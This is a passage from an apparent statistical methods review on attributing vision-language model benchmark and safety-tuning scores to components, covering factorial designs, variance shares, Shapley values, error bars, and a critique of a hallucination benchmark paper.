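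Tuning hyperparameters for only one combination of components can make effects appear where there are none. Suppose all four pairs of two encoders and two language models could reach 86 on POPE, but the researchers tune the learning rate only for the reference pair. If the other three pairs each lose one point as a result, the scores are 86, 85, 85 and 85. The new encoder and the new language model then each seem to have a main effect of −0.5 points, with an interaction of +0.5 points.

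A fair comparison gives every cell the same search budget, such as three learning rates. For eight 13B models, three full runs per cell would take 24 machine-days instead of 8. Shorter trials use less compute but are less reliable.

### Does the gain from alignment depend on the components?

To test this, researchers give every cell the same alignment training and calculate

gain = score after tuning − score before tuning

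Researchers compare the average gain from alignment training across encoders, across projectors and across language models. Differences between components before alignment will persist afterwards if the gains are equal, but if they are unequal, a component that looks safer before alignment may not be safer in the finished model.

Alignment training is the same across models when they get the same examples, the same number of steps and an equally thorough search for a learning rate. Preference data made from one model's own answers correct that model's mistakes, so they may suit the other models less well. Training another copy of each model for equally long on ordinary questions about images would show how much of the gain comes from additional training of any kind.

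Failing to find a difference doesn't establish independence. Suppose the gain in one cell varies with a standard deviation of 3 points between repeated tuning runs. In the 16-cell design, comparing the four gains for one encoder with the four for the other has a standard error of

3 × √(1/4 + 1/4) ≈ 2.1 points

The 95% interval is then about ±4 points, so a real difference of 4 points could show up as zero. Three tuning runs per cell would narrow the interval to about ±2.4 points.

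The choice of scale matters too, as results from visual self-fulfilling alignment (VSFA) show. This method trains a model on neutral questions about computer-generated images of threatening scenes, without any examples of refusals. It updates the language model with LoRA and leaves the encoder frozen. The main experiments used 700 images and 4,200 questions. These are the average attack success rates on three safety tests:

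| Model | Before → after | Drop, points | Relative drop | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.8% → 14.2% | 24.6 | 63% | 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42.1% → 15.9% | 26.2 | 62% | 3.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 48.5% → 18.7% | 29.8 | 62% | 4.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68.7% → 23.8% | 45.0 | 65% | 7.0 |

LLaVA-1.5 gained nearly twice as much as Qwen3-VL in percentage points, but all four models gained about the same relative to their starting rates. LLaVA-1.5 stands out again on the odds scale, where a rate p becomes p/(1 − p). Whether the gain appears independent of the model therefore depends on the scale, so researchers should choose one before they see the scores. Percentage points are the natural choice for counting how many harmful answers the tuning prevents.

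Results varied more between models in a smaller VSFA experiment with only 60 training images. Attack success on FigStep fell from 35.6% to 12.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B (a 66% relative drop), from 37.0% to 7.2% in Gemma 3 4B (81%), and from 49.8% to 17.6% in Llama 3.2 Vision 11B (65%). Gemma and Qwen started at nearly the same rate, so the starting point doesn't explain why Gemma improved more. These results can't be added to the table above because the amount of training and the test differed.

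Yang and colleagues also compared VSFA with two other defences, AdaShield (a defensive prompt) and tuning on VLGuard, on the four main models, so their study does fully cross models with defences. On FigStep, the better of these two depended on the model. AdaShield worked better in three of the models, but in LLaVA-1.5 tuning on VLGuard had the lower attack success rate, at 8.8% against 12.4% for AdaShield.

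But the study does not cross the components, because it starts from released models that also differ in training data and earlier safety work. Even the two LLaVA models, which both use CLIP, differ in language model, training data and how they handle large images.

Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example of unequal gains in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*. They trained models to recognize when individually harmless pictures are harmful together, such as pictures of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. The test has 574 sets of pictures, half of them safe. The same training examples raised accuracy from 70.6% to 91.1% in Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 79.1% to 85.9% in InternVL3-8B, which had been the more accurate model before training.

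The gains differ by 13.7 points, with a standard error of about 3 points from the choice of test items, so sampling alone is unlikely to explain the difference. A more plausible explanation is that the models started with different biases. Before training, Qwen3-VL recognised 96% of the safe sets but only 45% of the unsafe ones, because it tended to call everything safe. Training raised its score on unsafe sets to 92% and lowered it on safe sets to 90%. InternVL3 started out more balanced, at 77% and 81%, so it had less bias to correct. The paper describes its training settings for Qwen3-VL-8B, and the same settings may also have suited InternVL3 less well.

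Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-4B, which reached 87.6%, but they give no score from before training, so its gain is unknown. All three models learned to classify images, and they may not have become more likely to refuse harmful requests. As with VSFA, the comparison is between whole released models, so it doesn't show which component accounts for the difference in gain. Researchers could test this by pairing the encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B with each of the two language models, training a new projector for each of the four pairs, and then giving every pair the same safety training.

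## Dividing score differences among components

Training every combination of several encoders and language backbones produces a table of scores. Analysis of variance divides the variation in those scores into shares for the encoder, the language backbone, their interaction and noise. These shares describe only the models in the table, so a statement such as "the encoder explains 83% of the variation in hallucination" can be correct for those models but misleading about others.

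### The two-way model

Suppose there are I encoders, J language backbones and R training runs of each pair. The score of run r with encoder i and language backbone j is

yᵢⱼᵣ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼᵣ

Here μ is the mean of all the scores. The encoder effect aᵢ is the mean score with encoder i minus μ, and bⱼ is the same for language backbone j. The interaction cᵢⱼ is the difference between the pair's mean score and the additive prediction μ + aᵢ + bⱼ. The noise eᵢⱼᵣ is the difference between one run and its pair's mean. (These effects are distances from a mean, so with two options per part they are half the size of the main effects and interactions in the previous section.)

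To get the shares, move μ to the left-hand side, square both sides and add up the results for all runs. If every pair has the same number of runs, products of different terms, such as aᵢbⱼ, add up to zero, because the effects of each kind balance out around their mean. Only the squares remain:

Σ (yᵢⱼᵣ − μ)² = RJ Σ aᵢ² + RI Σ bⱼ² + R Σ cᵢⱼ² + Σ eᵢⱼᵣ²

The four terms on the right are the sums of squares for the encoder, the language backbone, the interaction and noise. Dividing each by the total gives its share.

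### The POPE grid in *LeVLJEPA*

*LeVLJEPA* has a complete grid of four encoders and two language models, all frozen, with three random seeds for training each pair's projector. Three of the encoders share an architecture and learned from the same 92 million or so image-caption pairs, but with different objectives: InfoNCE (the objective behind CLIP), SigLIP and the paper's own method. The fourth has random weights, so its scores show how well a model does without useful visual features. These are the POPE accuracies, with standard deviations across seeds:

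| Encoder | Llama-1B | Qwen-1.5B | Mean | Encoder effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.6 ± 1.3 | 52.4 ± 0.7 | 51.0 | −13.2 |
| InfoNCE | 65.8 ± 2.4 | 71.5 ± 0.4 | 68.65 | +4.45 |
| SigLIP | 62.0 ± 1.5 | 70.4 ± 1.7 | 66.2 | +2.0 |
| LeVLJEPA | 66.9 ± 2.6 | 75.0 ± 1.2 | 70.95 | +6.75 |
| Mean | 61.075 | 67.325 | 64.2 | |

The language-model effects are −3.125 for Llama and +3.125 for Qwen. For the random encoder with Llama, the additive prediction is 64.2 − 13.2 − 3.125 = 47.875. The actual score is 49.6, so the interaction is +1.725. The other three encoders have interactions of +0.275, −1.075 and −0.925 with Llama, and the same values with opposite signs with Qwen. The sums of squares are then:

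encoder = 3 × 2 × (13.2² + 4.45² + 2.0² + 6.75²) = 1,461.6

language model = 3 × 4 × (3.125² + 3.125²) = 234.4

interaction = 3 × 2 × (1.725² + 0.275² + 1.075² + 0.925²) = 30.4

noise = (3 − 1) × (sum of the eight squared standard deviations) = 42.9

The last line assumes that the paper calculates standard deviations in the usual way, dividing by R − 1. The total is 1,769.3, so the encoder accounts for 83%, the language model for 13%, and the interaction and noise for about 2% each. The noise term covers only variation from training the projector. The researchers used one pretrained copy of each encoder, so the grid can't show how much the scores would change if they repeated the pretraining.

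### Dropping one weak encoder

Nobody would build a VLM around an encoder with random weights. Without that row, the same calculation gives a very different answer:

| Source | Accuracy, four encoders | Accuracy, three trained encoders | F1, three trained encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 83% | 19% | 1% |
| Language model | 13% | 69% | 70% |
| Interaction | 2% | 2% | 13% |
| Noise | 2% | 11% | 16% |

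When the random encoder is removed, the language model's share of the variation in accuracy rises from 13% to 69%, although its effect is almost the same. Qwen leads Llama by an average of 6.25 points with all four encoders and 7.4 points with the three trained ones. The share rises because the random encoder had supplied most of the total variation. Like the score ranges compared earlier, a share therefore depends on which encoders and language models the researchers chose. The gap between two particular encoders doesn't change when other encoders are removed. The LeVLJEPA encoder beats SigLIP by an average of 4.75 points in both versions of the grid, so papers should report differences in points alongside any shares.

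When the metric is F1 instead of accuracy, the encoder's share almost disappears and the interaction's share grows. The LeVLJEPA encoder has the lowest F1 of the three trained encoders with Llama (66.6) and the highest with Qwen (75.8). With Llama, the LeVLJEPA model answers "yes" close to 50% of the time, while the InfoNCE and SigLIP models answer "yes" more often, which tends to raise F1. On accuracy, the encoders rank in the same order with both language models, which the paper takes as evidence that the ranking reflects the visual features rather than an interaction. On F1, the order differs between the two language models.

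### One run per cell

With a single run of each pair, the pair's mean is just that run's score. The calculation then gives a noise of exactly zero, however much the scores would vary if someone repeated the training. All the noise ends up in the interaction:

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + bⱼ + (cᵢⱼ + eᵢⱼ)

No analysis of the table can separate the two terms in brackets. For a grid of four encoders and two language models, the statistical model has one mean, three free encoder effects, one free language-model effect and three free interactions. Estimating these eight quantities uses all eight scores, leaving no data to estimate noise from.

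If single runs vary with a standard deviation of σ, noise adds (I − 1)(J − 1)σ² to the interaction's sum of squares on average, even when there is no real interaction. For the three trained encoders in *LeVLJEPA*, the three seeds give a σ² of 3.21, so noise alone should produce about 2 × 3.21 = 6.4. The actual figure is 6.6, so there is no sign of a real interaction in accuracy among those encoders. A study with one run per pair could easily have reported an interaction.

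With the random encoder included, noise should produce about 8.0, but the actual figure is 30.4. An F-test comparing the two, adjusted for degrees of freedom, gives a p-value of about 0.03. The gap is probably large because neither language model can do much better than guess when the encoder supplies no useful features, so Qwen has little room to outperform Llama.

Cocchi and colleagues trained each of their pairs only once, so the 1.2-point shortfall calculated earlier from four of their models could be interaction, noise or both. The shortfall combines four scores, so its standard error is 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of a score across repeated training runs. If σ were 0.6 points, the shortfall would be only one standard error from zero. A research group that can't repeat a whole grid could retrain a few pairs to estimate σ for the rest, provided that the noise is similar throughout.

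### Shapley shares for an upgrade

Developers often replace several parts at once and then want to know how much of the improvement each part provided. Suppose a new encoder, projector and language backbone together raise a model's accuracy on a hallucination test by 12 points. These are invented gains over the old model for every combination of new parts:

| New parts | Gain, points |
|---|---|
| Encoder | 2 |
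| Projector | 0 |
| Language backbone | 3 |
| Encoder and projector | 5 |
| Encoder and language backbone | 6 |
| Projector and language backbone | 3 |
| All three | 12 |

A developer who replaces the encoder, then the projector, then the language backbone would credit the encoder with 2 points, the projector with 3 and the language backbone with 7. In the reverse order, the encoder would get 9 points, the projector 0 and the language backbone 3. The step-by-step results for LLaVA-1.5 also depend on the order of the changes, in which the larger language model came last.

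Lloyd Shapley proposed a way round this in 1953, as a method for dividing a reward among players who cooperate. It averages each part's gain over all possible orders:

| Order of replacement | Encoder | Projector | Language backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, projector, backbone | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Encoder, backbone, projector | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Projector, encoder, backbone | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| Projector, backbone, encoder | 9 | 0 | 3 |
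| Backbone, encoder, projector | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Backbone, projector, encoder | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

For n parts, with v(S) as the gain from replacing the set of parts S, the Shapley value of part j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with j added) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain j. The values always add up to the total gain, here 12 points. The main effects of a factorial design needn't do so. For these numbers they are 4.75, 2.25 and 4.25, which add up to 11.25. A part that never changes the score gets zero, and two parts that always contribute equally get equal values.

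A Shapley value may be the wrong number for a decision, even though those properties make the division fair. In this example, replacing only the projector gains nothing, so its 2.5-point share is irrelevant to a developer who can't change the other parts. Like shares of variance, Shapley values also depend on which old and new parts are compared. The method needs scores from all eight models, and if each score has a standard error of σ, each Shapley value has a standard error of about 0.75σ.

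### What MM-SHAP measures

Another use of Shapley values in this field looks similar but answers a different question. In *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022), the "players" are pieces of one input to one finished model, namely text tokens and image patches. The method hides different subsets of them and records how the probability of the model's answer changes. It then adds up the absolute Shapley values for each kind of input:

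text share = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

where Φ_T is the total for text tokens and Φ_I the total for image patches. (The Shapley formula printed in the paper lacks a division by n, but this cancels out in the text share.)

The method originally covered models that score how well an image and a sentence match. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), the researchers extended it to models that write answers. On 100 questions from VQAv2, the text shares were:

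| Model | Text share |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | 97% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | 89% |
| BakLLaVA | 87% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 85% |

The language backbone processes the image patches as well as the text, so a low image share could come from an uninformative encoder or from a backbone that makes little use of good features. The first row therefore does not show that the backbone causes 97% of the model's errors. The two LLaVA-NeXT models differ mainly in their language backbone, and their image shares are 3% and 11%, so changing the backbone can change the share that MM-SHAP assigns to the image.

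The text share can also change when the components stay the same. It fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the researchers asked the models to explain their answers. The score also doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, since a patch that pushes the model towards a hallucination counts as much as one that pushes it towards the truth. MM-SHAP is useful for checking whether a model relies on the picture, but dividing responsibility among components requires comparing models with different components.

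### Mixed-effects models and *DEPART*

Larger studies add dimensions to the table, such as several benchmarks and thousands of questions, and a mixed-effects model can handle these. It estimates some effects separately (fixed effects) and treats others as draws from a normal distribution whose spread it estimates (random effects). Estimates for cells with little data then move towards the average, which keeps a few odd scores from producing large apparent effects.

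Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, used this approach to study why text-only language models do better in some languages than in others. They tested seven open models with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks covering 63 languages. Their simplest model was

score = μ + τₜ + αₗ + uₘ + ε

where τₜ is a fixed effect for benchmark t, and αₗ and uₘ are random effects for language l and model m. On tests of understanding, the language effects had a standard deviation of 0.078, so a typical language scored about 8 percentage points above or below average. The researchers then added facts about each language, including its script, its family and its distance from English. The standard deviation of what remained was 0.035, so these facts explained about

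1 − 0.035² / 0.078² ≈ 80%

of the variance between languages. The published estimate is 79%, with a 90% interval from 57% to 93%.

A fuller version of the model included interactions. It divided the remaining variance as follows, after taking out the average difficulty of each benchmark:

| Source | Understanding | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 66.7% | 12.7% |
| Benchmark × model | 13.6% | 46.3% |
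| Differences in how tokenization affects each model | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Model × language | 6.9% | 9.4% |
| Benchmark × language | 3.6% | 4.3% |
| Language, unexplained | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Noise | 6.3% | 13.8% |

Models' reasoning scores depended more on the particular benchmark than on the model's general ability, so a model's average over reasoning benchmarks is a poor guide to its score on any one of them. In the third row, splitting words into more tokens had almost no effect on reasoning when averaged over models, but the effect varied by about 6 points in either direction from model to model. Uppadhyay and colleagues left out the three-way interaction between model, benchmark and language, which they could not have separated from noise with only one score for each combination.

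A study of VLM components could use a similar model for individual answers:

log [p / (1 − p)] = μₜ + aᵢₜ + bⱼₜ + cᵢⱼₜ + qₖ + uᵣ

Here p is the probability that the model from training run r answers question k correctly, and t is the benchmark that the question comes from. The encoder effect aᵢₜ can differ between benchmarks, so an encoder could help with reading text and make no difference on POPE. The random effect qₖ represents how easy the question is, and uᵣ represents chance variation between training runs. Questions about the same photograph also need a shared random effect, because a confusing photograph can make all of them harder.

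Random effects work poorly for a component with few options. With m options, the relative standard error of their estimated variance is about √(2 / (m − 1)). This is 58% for the seven models in *DEPART* and 141% for the two language models in *LeVLJEPA*, so the second estimate is almost useless. Researchers with two or three language backbones should treat them as fixed effects and limit their conclusions to those backbones. The grid of 70 encoders in the previous section is better suited to random effects, with a relative error of 17%. Researchers could also use it to estimate how much of the variance between encoders comes from known differences, such as image resolution or the amount of pretraining data.

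### How much scores change when training is repeated

Papers that report results "over several seeds" may have repeated either the test or the training. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points from testing the same Qwen3-VL-8B three times. *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery* (2026) describes retraining as infeasible because fine-tuning one VLM took about 24 hours on eight A100 GPUs. It changed only the seed for generating answers, at a setting that allows little randomness. Neither result shows how much the score would change if the model were retrained.

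The amount that scores vary between repeated training runs differs widely across studies. In *Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026), the POPE scores from three runs of further training on Qwen3.5-2B had a standard deviation of only 0.09 points. In *LeVLJEPA*, the standard deviations for POPE accuracy reach 2.6. The amount of new training probably explains much of the gap. Qwen3.5-2B already scored 89.57 on POPE, and the further training changed that by only 0.07 points on average, whereas each *LeVLJEPA* run had to train a new projector. An older study, *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022), trained models for a range of vision-language tasks with ten seeds each, and the largest standard deviation was 0.87 points.

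A standard deviation estimated from only three runs is very rough. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to more than six times the estimate. For the standard deviation of 0.09 points above, the interval is 0.05 to 0.57 points.

### Errors from the choice of questions

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a sample from all the questions it could have contained. A model's score then has a sampling error, but comparing two models on the same questions partly cancels it, because both tend to find the same ones hard. For a comparison, Miller recommends taking the difference between the models on each question:

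SE = √(variance of the differences / n)

One version of POPE has 3,000 questions, as *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. Suppose model A gets 87% of them right and model B gets 86%. Treating the two scores as independent gives their difference a standard error of 0.88 points, so a one-point lead is unremarkable. But suppose that A alone is right on 90 questions, B alone is right on 60, and otherwise both are right or both are wrong. The paired standard error is then

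√((0.05 − 0.01²) / 3,000) ≈ 0.41 points

and the lead is almost 2.5 standard errors. Papers usually publish only the totals, so readers can't do this calculation themselves.

POPE needs one more correction because it has six questions about each photograph. If the models' differences on those six questions are related, 3,000 questions provide less information than 3,000 independent ones. Miller therefore calculates standard errors by cluster, which for POPE would mean by photograph. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, this made the standard error three times as large.

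Even a correct paired test compares two trained models, not two encoders. To generalise to the encoders, the error has to include training noise. With R runs per encoder, it is roughly

SE² = (paired question error)² + 2σ² / R

If σ is 0.5 points, the example's standard error rises from 0.41 to 0.82 points with one run per encoder, and the one-point lead is no longer convincing. With three runs per encoder, the standard error is 0.58 points. *VANTAGE-Bench* calls the choice of questions the main source of uncertainty, while *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs of a language model was about twice the error that papers usually quote. These claims seem to conflict, but the first concerns comparisons of finished models and the second concerns comparisons of training recipes, which include experiments on components.

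The same formulas help in planning a study. Under Miller's approach, having an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference at the 5% level takes about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.05 / 0.01² ≈ 3,900

independent questions if the models disagree on 5% of them. A safety test with 100 requests, on which the models disagree 20% of the time, could reliably detect only a difference of about 12.5 points. Adding questions does nothing about training noise. If σ is 1 point, detecting a one-point difference between two encoders takes about 16 training runs of each, even with unlimited questions.

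Some errors don't show up in either calculation. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) tested different ways of reading a "yes" or "no" from a model's output. Some evaluation code looks up the probabilities of fixed token IDs, which are right for LLaVA-1.5 but can stand for other words in a model with a different tokenizer. For LLaVA-1.6-Mistral on the adversarial version of POPE, two versions of this code gave F1 scores of 66.67 and 0, while reading the answer correctly gave 85.21. In a two-way analysis, an error like this would count as an effect of the language backbone, and it would look stable across seeds.

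### Many comparisons at once

Comparing four encoders on 12 benchmarks takes 72 tests, because there are six pairs of encoders to compare on each benchmark. With a 5% threshold, about 3.6 tests would look significant on average even if all the encoders were equally good. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0007 here. It makes false findings rare but misses many real differences.

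The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, and Uppadhyay and colleagues used it when they compared groups of languages. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k / m, where k is its position in the list. The comparison with that p-value and all those before it count as findings. This is meant to keep false findings to about 5% of all findings on average.

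The three trained encoders in *LeVLJEPA* show how the choice of correction can matter. These are their differences in POPE accuracy, averaged over both language models, with p-values calculated from the published standard deviations:

| Comparison | Difference, points | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeVLJEPA − SigLIP | 4.75 | 0.0006 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
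| InfoNCE − SigLIP | 2.45 | 0.035 | 0.017 | 0.033 |
| LeVLJEPA − InfoNCE | 2.3 | 0.046 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

Only the first difference is significant under the Bonferroni correction. All three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg because the third p-value is just below its threshold; if it were slightly larger, only the first difference would be significant. These p-values also don't account for errors from the choice of questions or from pretraining each encoder only once, so the lead over InfoNCE is much less certain than the lead over SigLIP. Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing one main comparison and one main score before they train the models.

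## Checking a published claim about architecture and hallucination

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?*, link three kinds of hallucination to design choices in VLMs, which they call LVLMs. Their conclusions are specific enough for a developer to act on. For example, they recommend higher-resolution encoders to stop a model confusing objects that look alike. But they name no checkpoints and give no training details, and many of their comparisons use models that other groups released. The methods in earlier sections can show which conclusions are correct.

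### The image pairs and the scores

He and colleagues built the CoSimUE benchmark from 500 COCO photographs and copies edited with FLUX, an image generator. The edits target two kinds of error. A co-occurrence hallucination is an object that the model reports because it often appears in such scenes. To provoke these, the researchers had GPT-5 suggest likely objects and used FLUX to redraw the photograph from a description that included them. A similarity hallucination occurs when the model confuses things that look alike. To provoke these, they kept the original description and used FLUX to make small random changes to the picture.

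Each pair of images has a question such as "Is there a seagull in the image?", and the correct answer is "yes" for one image and "no" for the other. The main score is

pair accuracy = pairs with both answers right / all pairs

A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 25% on average. This scoring is an advantage over POPE's F1, which can rise when a model says "yes" more often. The edited images are also fairly convincing. After a manual check removed the failures, people told them from originals with 57.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

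The third kind, uncertainty hallucination, is a confident answer to a question that can't be answered from the image, such as what a car's owner is named. CoSimUE has 100 such questions. Six AI models rate each answer from 0 (definite) to 1 (uncertain), and the average ratings add up to a score out of 100.

This score is a weaker measure than pair accuracy. All six judges are also in the ranking, so they rate their own answers. They are told to rate only how uncertain the text is, which rewards vague answers. MiniGPT-4 scores 45.2 for uncertainty, above GPT-5's 38.6, although its pair accuracy is 26.4%, about what random guessing would give. Rating answers to questions that have clear answers would show which models hedge about everything.

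### What the paper claims

According to the abstract, adding parameters has little effect on any of the three kinds of hallucination. Larger and better-trained language models can reduce co-occurrence errors, better encoders and higher resolution reduce similarity errors, and effective alignment reduces uncertainty errors. Improving vision and alignment together helps most. "Alignment" here means how thoroughly developers train the model to connect images with text, and on what data. It doesn't mean safety training.

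According to the conclusion, better alignment reduces co-occurrence errors, an effect the abstract attributes to the language model. Two claims in the abstract are also hard to reconcile, that size has little effect and that larger language models help with co-occurrence errors.

The results don't favour either version. The strongest evidence on alignment comes from mPLUG-Owl, an early VLM. Its co-occurrence accuracy was 6.8% after pretraining, 17.5% after LoRA tuning and 27.2% after full fine-tuning. But its similarity and uncertainty scores also rose, so the benefits of the extra training weren't specific to co-occurrence. The 6.8% score is far below what random guessing would achieve, which suggests that the pretrained model often gave the same answer to both images or gave no usable answer.

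### Near-clean and bundled comparisons

| Comparison | What He and colleagues credit | What else changed | Change on similarity pairs, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, 224 → 336 pixels | resolution | encoder weights, number of visual tokens | +3.0 and +3.1 |
| LLaVA-1.6, Vicuna 7B → 13B | language-model size | width of the projector | 0.0 |
| BLIP-2 → InstructBLIP | visual processing | instruction data, how the connector uses the prompt | +8.1 |
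| LLaVA-1.5 → 1.6, 7B | resolution and alignment | whether the encoder is trained | +24.1 |
| GLM-4.5's first place | depth, attention heads, a localisation module | everything else about the model | no baseline |

The first two comparisons vary little besides the size of the language model. The LLaVA project's announcement of LLaVA-1.6 (LLaVA, 2024) lists the same data and training stages for the 7B and 13B versions. The projector does grow, from 21 to 31.5 million parameters, because the larger language model takes longer vectors. With the larger model, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on co-occurrence pairs and did not change on similarity pairs. These results fit the claim that size matters little, as do the project's own POPE scores of 86.5 for the 7B model and 86.2 for the 13B.

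Other model families fit the claim less well. With a larger version of the FLAN-T5 language model, accuracy on similarity pairs fell by 12.3 points in BLIP-2 and rose by 11.6 in InstructBLIP. "Limited impact" describes these large, opposite changes poorly, even though they average close to zero. The paper's comparison of model sizes also leaves out LLaVA-1.5, although other tables give scores for both sizes. The 7B model got 47.7% of similarity pairs right, while the 13B model got only 35.6%.

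The paper presents the change from BLIP-2 to InstructBLIP as a comparison of vision encoders, but much of what changed is outside the encoder. *Visual Funnel* (2025) explains that InstructBLIP's Q-Former processes the prompt as well as the image. According to Liu and colleagues, InstructBLIP's developers tuned only this connector on instruction data, which included academic question-answering sets. He and colleagues report that the switch to InstructBLIP reduced similarity errors and increased co-occurrence errors.

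The POPE results that Liu and colleagues published for 14B models independently support the increase in co-occurrence errors. InstructBLIP trails BLIP-2 by 1.9 points when the absent objects are random and by 8.9 points when they are common in such scenes. The improvement on similarity is less certain. It holds with the larger FLAN-T5, but with the smaller one, similarity accuracy fell from 43.3% with BLIP-2 to 27.5% with InstructBLIP.

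LLaVA-1.6 takes images with four times as many pixels as LLaVA-1.5. Its developers also used a new instruction mixture, with more charts, documents and answers written by GPT-4V, and trained the whole model in the second stage instead of keeping the encoder frozen. He et al. conclude that improving vision and alignment jointly is the key to reliable models. But they tested no model with only the visual changes or only the alignment changes, so they can't tell whether the two need to be combined. Their other combinations, such as language model plus vision, start from different model families, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable.

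The gain of 24.1 points is also much larger than the change on POPE, where the 7B model went from 85.9 to 86.5. CoSimUE may detect improvements that POPE misses, as the earlier tests with replaced objects suggest. Some of the gain may come from a change in bias, since the share of "yes" answers in the 13B models fell from 84% to 65%.

The inference from GLM-4.5 has the least support. GLM-4.5 had the highest pair accuracy of the 16 models, 85.4%, and He and colleagues attribute this to its deep, narrow network, its many attention heads and its module for locating objects. But no other model in the study differs from it only in depth, so its training data could equally be the reason.

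### LLaVA version against resolution

One set of scores forms a complete two-by-two design. These are the percentages of similarity pairs that four 7B models got right:

| | CLIP-L, 224 pixels | CLIP-L, 336 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3 | 31.39 | 34.42 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 44.58 | 47.70 |

The effects are:

version = ½ [(44.58 − 31.39) + (47.70 − 34.42)] ≈ 13.2 points

resolution = ½ [(34.42 − 31.39) + (47.70 − 44.58)] ≈ 3.1 points

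interaction = ½ [(47.70 − 44.58) − (34.42 − 31.39)] ≈ 0.05 points

With one score per cell, each effect's share of the variation is proportional to its square. The squares are 175.2 for version, 9.5 for resolution and 0.002 for the interaction, so version accounts for about 95% of the variation, resolution for 5% and the interaction for almost none. For co-occurrence pairs, version accounts for 96% and resolution for 4%.

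So resolution, the factor that He and colleagues highlight in this table, makes less difference than model version. But the difference between versions can't be attributed to architecture alone, because several things changed at once. "LLaVA-1.3" probably refers to models built on Vicuna 1.3. In LLaVA's *Model Zoo*, the project's list of released weights, models with that language model have a linear projector, while LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer MLP. LLaVA-1.5 was also trained on more instruction data. The language model differs too, since FastChat, the software project that distributes Vicuna, lists Llama 1 as the base of Vicuna 1.3 and Llama 2 as the base of Vicuna 1.5.

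Liu and colleagues' step-by-step results suggest that data matters most. On MME's yes/no questions, adding one question-answering dataset and a prompt that specifies the answer format raised LLaVA's score from 809.6 to 1323.8. Replacing the linear projector with an MLP then added 31 points, and later increasing the resolution to 336 pixels added 24. Liu and colleagues explain that the original LLaVA tended to answer "yes" because it had seen so few yes/no questions in training. A model with that habit would fail most CoSimUE pairs, whatever information its encoder captured. The gains depend on the order of the steps, and results on MME may not carry over to CoSimUE, but the projector probably doesn't account for most of the 13 points.

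It is also unclear what three of the four models are. The *Model Zoo* lists LLaVA-1.5 only at 336 pixels. For the 7B version of Vicuna 1.3, it lists projectors at both resolutions but no visually instruction-tuned model, and it warns that models using these projectors without further training may produce garbled text. He and colleagues may have trained the missing models themselves. If they used the projectors without further training, the version effect includes the whole benefit of instruction tuning.

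### How many pairs a gain represents

The paper doesn't give the number of pairs of each kind, but the leaderboard scores imply 338 co-occurrence pairs and 174 similarity pairs. CoSimUE has 1,024 yes/no questions, which make 512 pairs. GPT-5 scored 71.01% on co-occurrence pairs, 75.86% on similarity pairs and 72.66% overall, which match 240 of 338, 132 of 174 and 372 of 512. Nearly all the other rows fit the same totals.

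One similarity pair is therefore worth 100/174 ≈ 0.57 points. He et al. report that the score on similarity pairs rises by 0.35 points when Mistral-7B replaces Vicuna-7B in LLaVA-1.6, and by 0.38 points when Vicuna replaces LLaMA in MiniGPT-4. Both gains are smaller than the value of a single pair.

The standard error of a score near 47% is

√(0.477 × 0.523 / 174) ≈ 3.8 points

The difference between LLaVA versions at 336 pixels, 13.3 points, is about 2.5 standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent. It is probably real. The resolution gain of 3.1 points is between five and six pairs. Suppose that exactly five pairs changed and all of them improved. A sign test, which asks how often a fair coin would land the same way five times in a row, gives

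p = 2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06

If six pairs improved and one got worse, p would be 0.13. The gain from 7B to 13B on co-occurrence pairs in LLaVA-1.6 is also five pairs, from 206 to 211, so the same limit applies. Higher resolution raised the score with both LLaVA versions, which strengthens the evidence, but both comparisons use the same questions. The tiny interaction between version and resolution is no evidence that they act independently, because scores this noisy could easily hide an interaction of several points.

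The claim that resolution helps with similarity errors in particular is even weaker. Co-occurrence accuracy also rose, by 1.8 and 1.2 points, so the claim depends on differences of only one to two points between uncertain gains.

Publishing each model's answers would allow the paired test that Miller recommends. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate this test from question-level results. Variation between training runs needs a separate check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. The equivalent here would be to train LLaVA-1.5 twice with different seeds and compare the two CoSimUE scores.

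### Scores that don't fit the pairs

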